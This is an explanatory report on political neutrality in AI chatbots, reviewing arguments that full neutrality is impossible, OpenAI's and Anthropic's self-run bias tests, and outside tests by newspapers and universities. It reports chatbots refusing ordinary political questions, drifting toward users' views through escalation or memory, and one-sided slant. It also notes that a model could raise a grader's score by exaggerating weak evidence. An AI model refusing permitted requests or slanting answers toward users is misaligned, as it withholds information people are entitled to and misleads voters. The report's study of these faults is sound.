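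The coin toss is neutral on average. If a million people insisted on a name in a two-person race, the chatbot would name each candidate about 500,000 times, usually to within 1,000. The answer is also honest, provided that the chatbot mentions the coin. But the user learns nothing about the candidates, and someone who doesn't realise the answer is a joke might take it as advice.

When a user insists that a chatbot name a candidate, the promise to follow users' wishes conflicts with the promise to give no opinion. The chatbot can avoid this conflict if the user supplies the values. It could compare the candidates' records on the issues the user lists and name the closer match, and do the same for a supporter of the other party. This would answer the question even-handedly, but the comparison could still be slanted, because the chatbot has to decide how much weight to give a vote cast ten years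 ago against a promise made last week.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Some researchers think no developer could keep a promise of complete neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Its argument has six main premises. The first four are philosophical and the last two are technical.

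1. Nobody can address a political topic without taking some kind of position. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political views too.
3. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral. Its consequences are uncertain, and the intentions behind it are never fully knowable.
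5. Developers rely on data and human judgements that contain biases, and they do not yet know how to remove them completely.
6. Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible in theory and in practice, but they still recommend that developers approximate it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

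The first premise is true, but a value can justify neutrality without favouring either party. A football referee can believe in fair play without supporting either team. Fisher and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They allow that neutrality of justification, which means not basing political principles on the superiority of one idea of the good life, may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. Someone who rejects tolerance will still find the result biased.

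The premise about the spectrum refutes only the idea that neutrality means taking a middle position. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps both sides equally and has no position on the spectrum.

Whether a chatbot favours one side by refusing to answer depends on the question. If it won't explain to tenants what rights they have against a landlord, the landlord probably benefits, but it is hard to see which side gains if it won't name its favourite candidate.

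The fourth premise is that a developer might be neutral without being able to show it, and that even-handedness is easier to check than intentions or consequences because it concerns the answers themselves. Anyone can give a chatbot two matching requests and compare the answers, though people will disagree about some of the comparisons.

The technical premises describe the technology as it is now, and Fisher and colleagues recognise this about the data. The premise about randomness concerns how often slanted answers occur. If a model slants 3% of its political answers to the left and 3% to the right, it has no net lean, but 60,000 of every million answers are slanted. Reducing both rates to 0.1% would cut that to 2,000. A developer can't eliminate slanted answers, but it can publish a limit on their rate and try to stay under it.

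The argument therefore succeeds against a promise like "no political bias in any direction", if readers take that promise literally. It is much weaker against a promise to treat matching requests alike within a stated margin, which is the promise a company would make if it wanted outsiders to hold it accountable.

### What the approximations give up

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each on five qualities.

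| Approach | What it involves | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Not answering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | A related reply that misses the question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable views in one answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
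| Uniform neutrality | Consistent answers whoever asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own politics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Publishing the model's general leanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many chatbots with different leanings | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the eight has all five qualities, but uniform neutrality comes closest. It means that a system's answer should hardly change with facts about the user, such as whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state. Fisher and colleagues write this as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *M* is the system, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of facts about the user. OpenAI's rule that a model must not guess a user's preferred viewpoint is similar, and it excludes reflective neutrality unless the user asks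 for it.

The five qualities do not include accuracy. A chatbot that told every user that a false claim was true would fully satisfy the formula for uniform neutrality. Developers have to promise truthfulness separately, and that promise can conflict with several of these approaches.

### The case against false balance

Presenting opposing views as equals can mislead people about how credible each view is. A reader who sees two paragraphs of equal length will naturally assume that experts are evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism" and list it as a cost of reasonable pluralism. They also point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer that insists on equal coverage may have to include worse sources.

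The conflict also arises on moral questions. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time.

In 2025, OpenAI tried to prevent false balance by telling its model to allocate attention in proportion to a view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". If 45% of voters believed a claim that only 2% of the relevant studies supported, the claim would get 225 words of a 500-word answer based on public acceptance, but 10 based on evidence. OpenAI did not explain how to combine the two measures, or whether "acceptance" meant acceptance by experts or by the public. If it meant the public, a successful misinformation campaign would increase the space given to a false claim.

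The main counterargument is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and they may get it wrong. Experts have sometimes been mistaken, and a company's staff may treat a disputed question as settled because everyone they know agrees. Users would then get a confident but slanted answer, which may be worse than an unhelpfully balanced one.

OpenAI's 2025 ranking of answers offers a way to think about this risk. From best to worst, it listed a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI gave only the order, but suppose for illustration that the five are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −6 points, and that the chatbot's answer has a probability *p* of being right.

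- A confident answer is worth 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 6, on average.
- A hedged answer is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

Hedging is better than silence if *p* is above 50%, and confidence is better than hedging if *p* is above about 83%. If a confident mistake did more damage, the second threshold would be higher. With these scores, the chatbot should be blunt about human responsibility for climate change and cautious about the minimum wage. The number of politicians who dispute a claim matters only if their disagreement is evidence that the claim might be wrong.

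### Why a chatbot might keep its opinions to itself

The best reason for a chatbot not to say which party it prefers is the number of people it talks to, though valuing candour may seem to imply that it should.

Suppose a newspaper columnist has 100,000 readers and changes the vote of one in 200, or 500 votes in all. A chatbot that gave 20 million voters the same advice, with the same success rate, would change 100,000 votes. Reaching as many people would take 200 such columnists, and they would disagree with each other. If each chose a side by tossing a coin, their net effect would typically be about 500 × √200, or roughly 7,000 votes. The chatbot's effect would be about 14 times as large because all its copies would favour the same candidate.

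Fisher and colleagues cite evidence of this danger from studies in which conversations with politically biased models changed people's opinions and decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both base their reticence on respect for users' independence. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the goal of an AI assistant "is to assist humanity, not to shape it".

There are reasonable objections to political neutrality. Some people want a chatbot with opinions, and American companies have a constitutional right to free speech. If there were many chatbots with different politics, they might balance each other as columnists do. But Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean liberal. Users would also need to know each chatbot's leanings to choose between them, and many would probably choose one that agreed with them.

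A more serious objection is that a chatbot that claims to have no opinion can still favour one side through the facts it selects, whereas users can at least discount an opinion it states openly. However, Fisher and colleagues report that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias, which limits how much disclosure helps. Developers should therefore look for hidden slant, but the risk of it is a poor reason to have chatbots openly endorse a side as well.

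Political neutrality doesn't justify withholding facts. Telling 20 million people which candidate to support would concentrate a great deal of political power in one company, but an accurate account of what each candidate voted for would help them decide for themselves, even if the facts embarrassed one side.

### Why refusing fails both aims

Refusing to discuss politics looks like the safest form of neutrality. A refusal contains no slanted facts or loaded words, and the user can see that the model has refused. Brookings found that Gemini consistently refused to answer two political quizzes, on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. The researchers counted this as a safeguard.

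A refusal gives the user no information, so it is not candid. It may not be neutral either. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of requests to argue for one party's policies and 20% of matching requests for the other's. Each refusal looks neutral on its own, but together they favour the first party.

Equal refusals can still affect some users more than others. A voter with time and education can find the information elsewhere, while someone who relied on the chatbot may go without it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that is prevented from learning its rights. OpenAI went further in 2025 and called refusal to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda" that implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks what happened at Tiananmen Square, and a chatbot helps the Chinese government's censorship if it refuses to answer or if it describes the square's history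 and architecture without mentioning the 1989 massacre.

OpenAI defines a political refusal as one without a valid reason under its own rules. Declining to express a preference is different, since a chatbot can decline to name its favourite candidate and still compare both candidates' records in as much detail as the user wants. Gemini's refusal to complete a political quiz is weak evidence of whether it would make such a comparison, because completing the quiz required it to state preferences, not provide information.

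## How do developers test their own neutrality, and what did they find?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political neutrality in autumn 2025, and each found little bias in its newest models. OpenAI scored each answer separately for slant, while Anthropic compared answers to matching requests from opposing political sides. Both companies wrote their own rubrics and used a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers.

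### OpenAI's 500 questions

OpenAI chose 100 topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural disputes such as parenting and gender roles. It wrote five questions on each topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. For example, one neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", and its charged conservative version is about why so many young women are "brainwashed to believe that children are a curse".

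OpenAI then wrote reference answers that followed its Model Spec and used them to develop a rubric with five types of bias. Three have already come up: dismissing the user's viewpoint (invalidation), for example by putting their words in scare quotes; amplifying the user's slant (escalation); and political refusals. The other two are presenting a political opinion as the model's own, and emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one (asymmetric coverage).

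The grader, a version of GPT-5, checked an answer for each type of bias and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased.

OpenAI reported that its two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its older models, GPT-4o and o3. It gave worst scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. A 30% cut would bring those to about 0.075 and 0.097.

These numbers are hard to interpret because even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, and its written account doesn't give their score. If they scored 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias above that level. If they scored 0.07, GPT-5 would be almost as good as OpenAI's idea of a perfect answer.

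An average score can also hide bias on charged questions. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and "moderate" bias on charged ones. If a model scored 0.02 on the three calmer versions of each question and 0.20 on the two charged ones, its average would be 0.092.

The bias usually took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Refusals and invalidation were rare. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the answers moved toward the user's view or away from it. Since escalation was much more common than invalidation, the models were probably more inclined to go along with angry liberals than with angry conservatives. The liberal questions may also have had more effect because they were angrier, since OpenAI describes no check that the two sets were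 equally provocative.

### Less than 0.01% of what?

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers every kind of answer, including recipes, computer code and holiday plans, which leave little room for political bias.

Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's answers are about politics. A million answers would then include 10,000 political ones, and at the published rate of 0.01%, up to 100 of the million would be biased. If all the biased answers were political, as one would expect, up to 1% of political answers could be biased, which is still low but 100 times the published rate.

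OpenAI doesn't give the political share of its traffic, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the political share at about 10% on Election Day. The table applies OpenAI's limit to each of these shares. The results are rough, because people may use ChatGPT differently from Claude and a conversation can contain many answers.

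| Assumed political share of answers | Highest possible share of political answers with bias |
|---|---|
| 0.51% (elections and voting only) | 2% |
| 1% (invented) | 1% |
| 5.75% (politics in a broad sense) | 0.17% |
| 10% (politics on Election Day) | 0.1% |

The rate could be much higher for charged questions. Suppose 1% of answers were political and one in 20 of those responded to a charged question. If all the bias occurred in those responses, 20% of them could be biased. OpenAI attributes its low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure depends on what users ask as well as how ChatGPT answers.

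The estimate is harder to check because OpenAI doesn't give the sample size or the score at which it counted an answer as biased. A tester who found no biased answers would need to have examined about 30,000 answers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. OpenAI must have used some cut-off score, since even its reference answers scored above zero.

OpenAI also left web search out of the test because search involves separate systems for choosing sources. That could be a large omission for elections. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. If ChatGPT searches about as often, many voters see answers of a kind OpenAI did not test.

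### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic has assessed political bias in its models since February 2025, at first by hand. That November it published an automated version, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support. In each pair, one request comes from the left and the other from the right. For example, one might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'.

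Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. Even-handedness measures whether both requests received answers with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair scores badly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. "Opposing perspectives" is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side's arguments, which is close to the previous section's both-sides coverage. The third measure is the share of requests that the tested model refused.

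| | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

(Anthropic first gave Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives as 28% and corrected it eleven days later.)

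The order of the top four models means little. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and Anthropic warns that results can vary between runs by more than that. Opus 4.1's one-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the lower scores of GPT-5 and Llama 4.

The score also leaves out the direction of any bias. Sonnet 4.5 fell short on about 81 pairs. It would score 94% whether the left got the better answer in all 81, which would be a small but consistent slant, or each side did better about half the time, which would just make the model slightly erratic.

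### How two one-sided essays can pass

Many pairs in Anthropic's test passed as even-handed although neither answer acknowledged an opposing view, like the pair of gun-law essays described earlier. Only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged one. Even if no pair had more than one such answer, 30% of pairs would have had none. Only 6% of pairs failed on even-handedness, so at least 24% of all pairs, or about 324, must have passed without an opposing view in either answer. The same calculation for Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, gives a minimum of 3%. The real shares are probably much higher, because in many pairs both answers must have acknowledged an opposing view.

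This is the right result for persuasive essays but less satisfactory if the user wanted the evidence evaluated. Anthropic's headline score averages over both kinds of task.

Even-handedness can also conflict with candour. Some of Anthropic's test requests ask what research supports a position, and the grader checks whether the two answers present similarly strong evidence. If 50 good studies support one side and three weak ones support the other, candid answers will not be equally strong. A grader that applied the criterion literally would give an honest model a lower score, which the model could raise by exaggerating the three weak studies. A perfect score may therefore not be desirable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measures factual errors separately, although both promise accuracy.

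### Why GPT-5 did well on one test and worse on the other

GPT-5 was the least biased OpenAI model in the company's own test but came fifth of six in Anthropic's. The two results are compatible because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models and the tests detect different faults.

Suppose a chatbot writes a brilliant essay for one party and a dull one for the other. OpenAI's grader scores each essay separately and accounts for the user's request for a one-sided piece, so it might pass both. Anthropic's grader compares the two, so it would detect the difference in quality.

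OpenAI's rubric would penalise a chatbot that warmly agrees with whatever each user believes, for escalation and for expressing political opinions. Anthropic's measure of even-handedness might not, because the chatbot gives users on opposing sides equally thorough and enthusiastic help. A developer that wanted to catch both this fault and unequal help would have to run both tests.

### Can a company mark its own answers?

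These results are open to the objection that the companies graded themselves. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's result relies on the company's internal definitions. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, the questions, the reference answers and the rubric, and its own model graded the answers. OpenAI says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. Training towards a rubric can improve the score without improving answers to questions that its writers didn't think of.

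The companies had reasons to want good results. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". However, Anthropic's grader scored models from Google and xAI slightly above Claude, which would be unlikely if it simply favoured Anthropic. Anthropic also published all its prompts and grader instructions, so anyone can repeat the test. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its instructions, which is enough to understand its method but not to reproduce the scores.

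Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85% of the time.

The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs were easy passes. The six models' average score was 89.5%. Two graders who each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree on 0.895² + 0.105², or about 81%. The real graders agreed 11 points more often than that, out of a possible 19. They were clearly responding to something in the answers, but they still disagreed on about one pair in 12.

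Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. The correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals, where 1 is perfect. The comparison covered only six models, so one outlier such as Llama 4 can strongly affect a correlation.

The graders also differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, which describes tests on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex or one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude, as grader, failed those pairs. Claude's grading seems closer to Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, but Llama 4's 66% depends on a strict grader.

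Two models can also agree and both be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude learned from similar text, so they could share a bias. For example, both might rate progressive vocabulary as neutral when conservatives would not. The best check would be to ask people from each party to rate the same answers and to publish the results by party, but neither company reports doing this. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review that would cover political conversations.

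### Unequal conditions and short conversations

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Claude's prompt included instructions on political even-handedness, which is what the test measured. GPT-5's score of 89% is for the underlying model and may not apply to ChatGPT. System prompts can't explain all the differences in scores, since Gemini came first without one and Llama 4 came last with one. Reasoning settings also differed. For example, Grok 4 could reason before answering, while Claude had that feature turned off.

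Each test request was a single message, but real users argue, complain and repeat themselves, and a model may drift towards their opinions over 20 messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports another test, which checks whether the model follows the company's rules on elections, such as refusing to write misinformation about voting. The model responded properly to 99.67% of single harmful requests but in only 90% of longer conversations. The longer tests were deliberately adversarial, so length alone may not account for the drop. Still, single-message scores probably overstate how well a model does in long conversations.

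OpenAI and Anthropic both focused their tests on the United States. OpenAI says early results suggest that its five types of bias apply in other regions, but it gives no scores for those regions. Anthropic also weighted all its topics equally, regardless of how much the public cares about them.

The test tasks also do not closely match what people ask. Anthropic found that most people who used Claude during the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-publicized races. A chatbot could write equally good essays on gun control for both parties and still slant its summary of an obscure ballot measure.

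### What did the companies report in 2026?

Developers often publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. During 2026, Anthropic continued to report results from its political neutrality tests in its system cards and election posts.

| Model | Date of report | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
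| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | September 2026 | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |

From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic traced the drop in failed pairs to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. A voter who wants to know a candidate's record wouldn't notice the improvement in humorous stories.

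Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's October post on the midterms gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handedness scores of 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot.

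At a score of 99%, the test is barely useful for comparing Claude models, because only about 14 of the 1,350 pairs fail. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs when they graded the test in 2025. If graders still disagree that often, they would differ on 108 pairs, and the choice of grader could matter more than any difference between the models. Anthropic has also adjusted the test several times, which changed the scores of older models. It left Claude Fable 5 out of one comparison because it had not rerun the model on the updated version. A rise from 94% to 99% is therefore better evidence that the models improved than of how much they improved.

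Anthropic also reported, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that the model gave opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5.1 later did so more often than any other recent Claude model on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product. Anthropic treats a higher rate as better, which is debatable when a user asks for a one-sided essay and gets one full of objections.

The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mainly covers what is new in their system card and has no separate heading for political neutrality, which suggests that nothing dramatic changed there.

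OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it would work on charged questions over the following months and looked forward to sharing results. It then released its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, including hacking, monitoring and resistance to misuse, but none of them concerns political bias. The omission shows OpenAI's priorities at the time, but it doesn't show that the company has stopped measuring neutrality.

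The 2025 comparison between companies is out of date. It included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now include one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026. In its cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compared Claude's neutrality only with that of other Claude models. If every company went back to reporting only its own test, customers couldn't tell which chatbot was more neutral, because a score of 0.1 on OpenAI's scale can't be converted into a percentage on Anthropic's.

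## What do outside tests of political balance show?

Outside tests of political balance give conflicting results, even for models from the same company. OpenAI's models leaned strongly left when they had to answer in 30 words or name a candidate, but were mostly neutral when they wrote longer texts about Swedish politics. The tests use different tasks and measure different kinds of neutrality, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

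### Thirty-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models on contested questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It sent the questions through developer interfaces, which bypass the chatbot apps, and instructed the models to answer in no more than 30 words and without using the first person. A reporter then sorted the answers by hand, according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

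GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the share of left-only answers at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing site Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

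These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by one answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22 answers, far too many to be chance. The Post also asked each question five times and had a model sort the repeated answers, and the shares stayed about the same.

Gemini's score shows a possible drawback of covering both sides. Asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini argued both for and against it. No other model argued for conquest, and many people would prefer the other models' answers for that reason.

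OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers the Post reported. Anthropic said that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more space for context. The companies behind Grok, DeepSeek and Arya did not respond.

### How readers from both parties saw the answers

The Post took its questions from research by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, who had asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI models' answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics.

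*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and xAI's models had the second-highest perceived slant after OpenAI's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked as the most left-wing model once the researchers had covered the major models released by late summer 2025.

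The most persuasive finding in this study is that Democrats noticed the same left-wing slant as Republicans, who might call a moderate answer left-wing because they stand further to the right. Still, the study measured perceptions, and Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be wrong and that an accurate one may look biased.

The researchers also told the models to be neutral. Without that instruction, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model that was given the instruction set out strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states disagree. Readers found the answers written under this instruction less biased and better, and Republicans noticed the largest improvement.

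One added instruction was therefore enough to change how the models came across. They could already write balanced answers but often didn't by default, and a developer can easily change a default. The same instruction might also make a model hedge about well-established facts. The 30 topics mostly concerned values, so the study didn't test this.

OpenAI disputed the finding. The researchers replied that they had assessed how the models appear to users, not what the companies intended (Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

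### Longer texts about Swedish politics

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on writing tasks (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The team combined each of 107 political issues, mostly from popular Swedish voter guides, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a policy brief. They worded each combination in a neutral, a supportive and an opposing form, and sent each model the resulting 24,717 requests in Swedish through a developer interface, for a total of 148,302.

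Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it or roughly balanced. The table shows, for each model, the number of issues on which at least half of its answers to the neutral requests fell into the same category.

| | Mainly supportive | Mainly neutral or mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
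| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

GPT was by far the most neutral model here, although a GPT model had been the most one-sided in the Post's test. But "supportive" in this table means agreeing with the proposal as worded, whichever party favours it. The proposals included both "Lower taxes" and "Increase the tax on petrol and diesel", and a model that supported both would be showing a tendency to agree more than a left- or right-wing lean. The neutral requests also encouraged supportive answers. The paper's own example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a balanced essay would be politically safer but not quite what the user asked for.

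Grok's answers also had a political direction. The team scored each model's position on an issue from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour). Grok scored 1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46, against an average of 0.83) and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (1.92, against 0.79). Conservatives would oppose the first gender proposal and support the second, so a habit of agreeing with the user can't explain both answers.

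In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's answers with Elon Musk's wish for a model closer to his own views. The connection is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

The researchers also measured how far each model was from each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

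Even the order of the parties is hard to interpret. The distance between a model and a party is the average absolute difference between their positions on 97 issues. The researchers coded parties' answers as 1 or 2 for agreement and −1 or −2 for disagreement, so a perfectly neutral model, with a position of 0 on every issue, would appear closest to whichever party answered least emphatically. GPT's distance was 1.52 from the Social Democrats and 1.78 from the Left Party, but much of that difference could come from how emphatically each party answered.

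The sorting is also provisional because two people have yet to finish checking a sample of 540 texts.

### Naming a candidate

On 21 October 2026 a research team called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races for Congress and governor. Convovo asked about each race three times through the developer interfaces, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, calculated the main results from Convovo's public data.

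| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

In the headline figures, which leave out refusals and other candidates, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all answers, these fall to 75% and 66%, which are still very lopsided.

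Forcing a model to choose a candidate is a good way to detect a lean, but these figures measure only how consistently each model preferred a party, not how strongly. A model that rated the Democrat 52 out of 100 and the Republican 48 in every race would name the Democrat every time, and so would one that rated them 95 and 5.

OpenAI replied that tests through the developer interface don't represent what people experience when they use ChatGPT. Convovo's own results support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to answer the same question.

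Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT itself at about the same time. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants sent election questions through their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. One request was for advice on how to vote in the Texas Senate race for someone mainly concerned about the cost of living.

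ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice (about 0.3%), and it had used its memory in both. Two model graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, also scored the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to 3 (favouring the Republicans). They were not told whether memory was on. Memory moved answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. By the project's estimate, an effect of about this size equals roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

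A tenth of a point is very little for one reader, but it matters more across millions of conversations, especially if users don't notice it. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. An average can also hide larger shifts. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory and an endorsement of the Democratic candidate, rated −3, with it. But ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so memory may not fully explain the difference.

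Other chatbots may hold back less. The day before the midterms, NPR reported that chatbots were recommending candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

### Quizzes and matching voters to parties

Brookings gave the consumer versions of seven chatbots the political compass test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types. If a chatbot refused to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Most answered after one or two reminders and leaned left. Gemini kept refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too, though it sometimes picked an option and said it had done so arbitrarily because the researchers insisted.

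Grok scored further right than before on the political compass test but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, yet half its answers in the Post's later test were exclusively left-leaning. A developer can evidently train a chatbot to choose conservative quiz answers without making it write conservative arguments. Arya also gave different answers to the same question 42.5% of the time.

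The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a similar test from February and March 2026 that used statements from Danish voter guides. Models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others gave answers that placed them at the centre or left of centre, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

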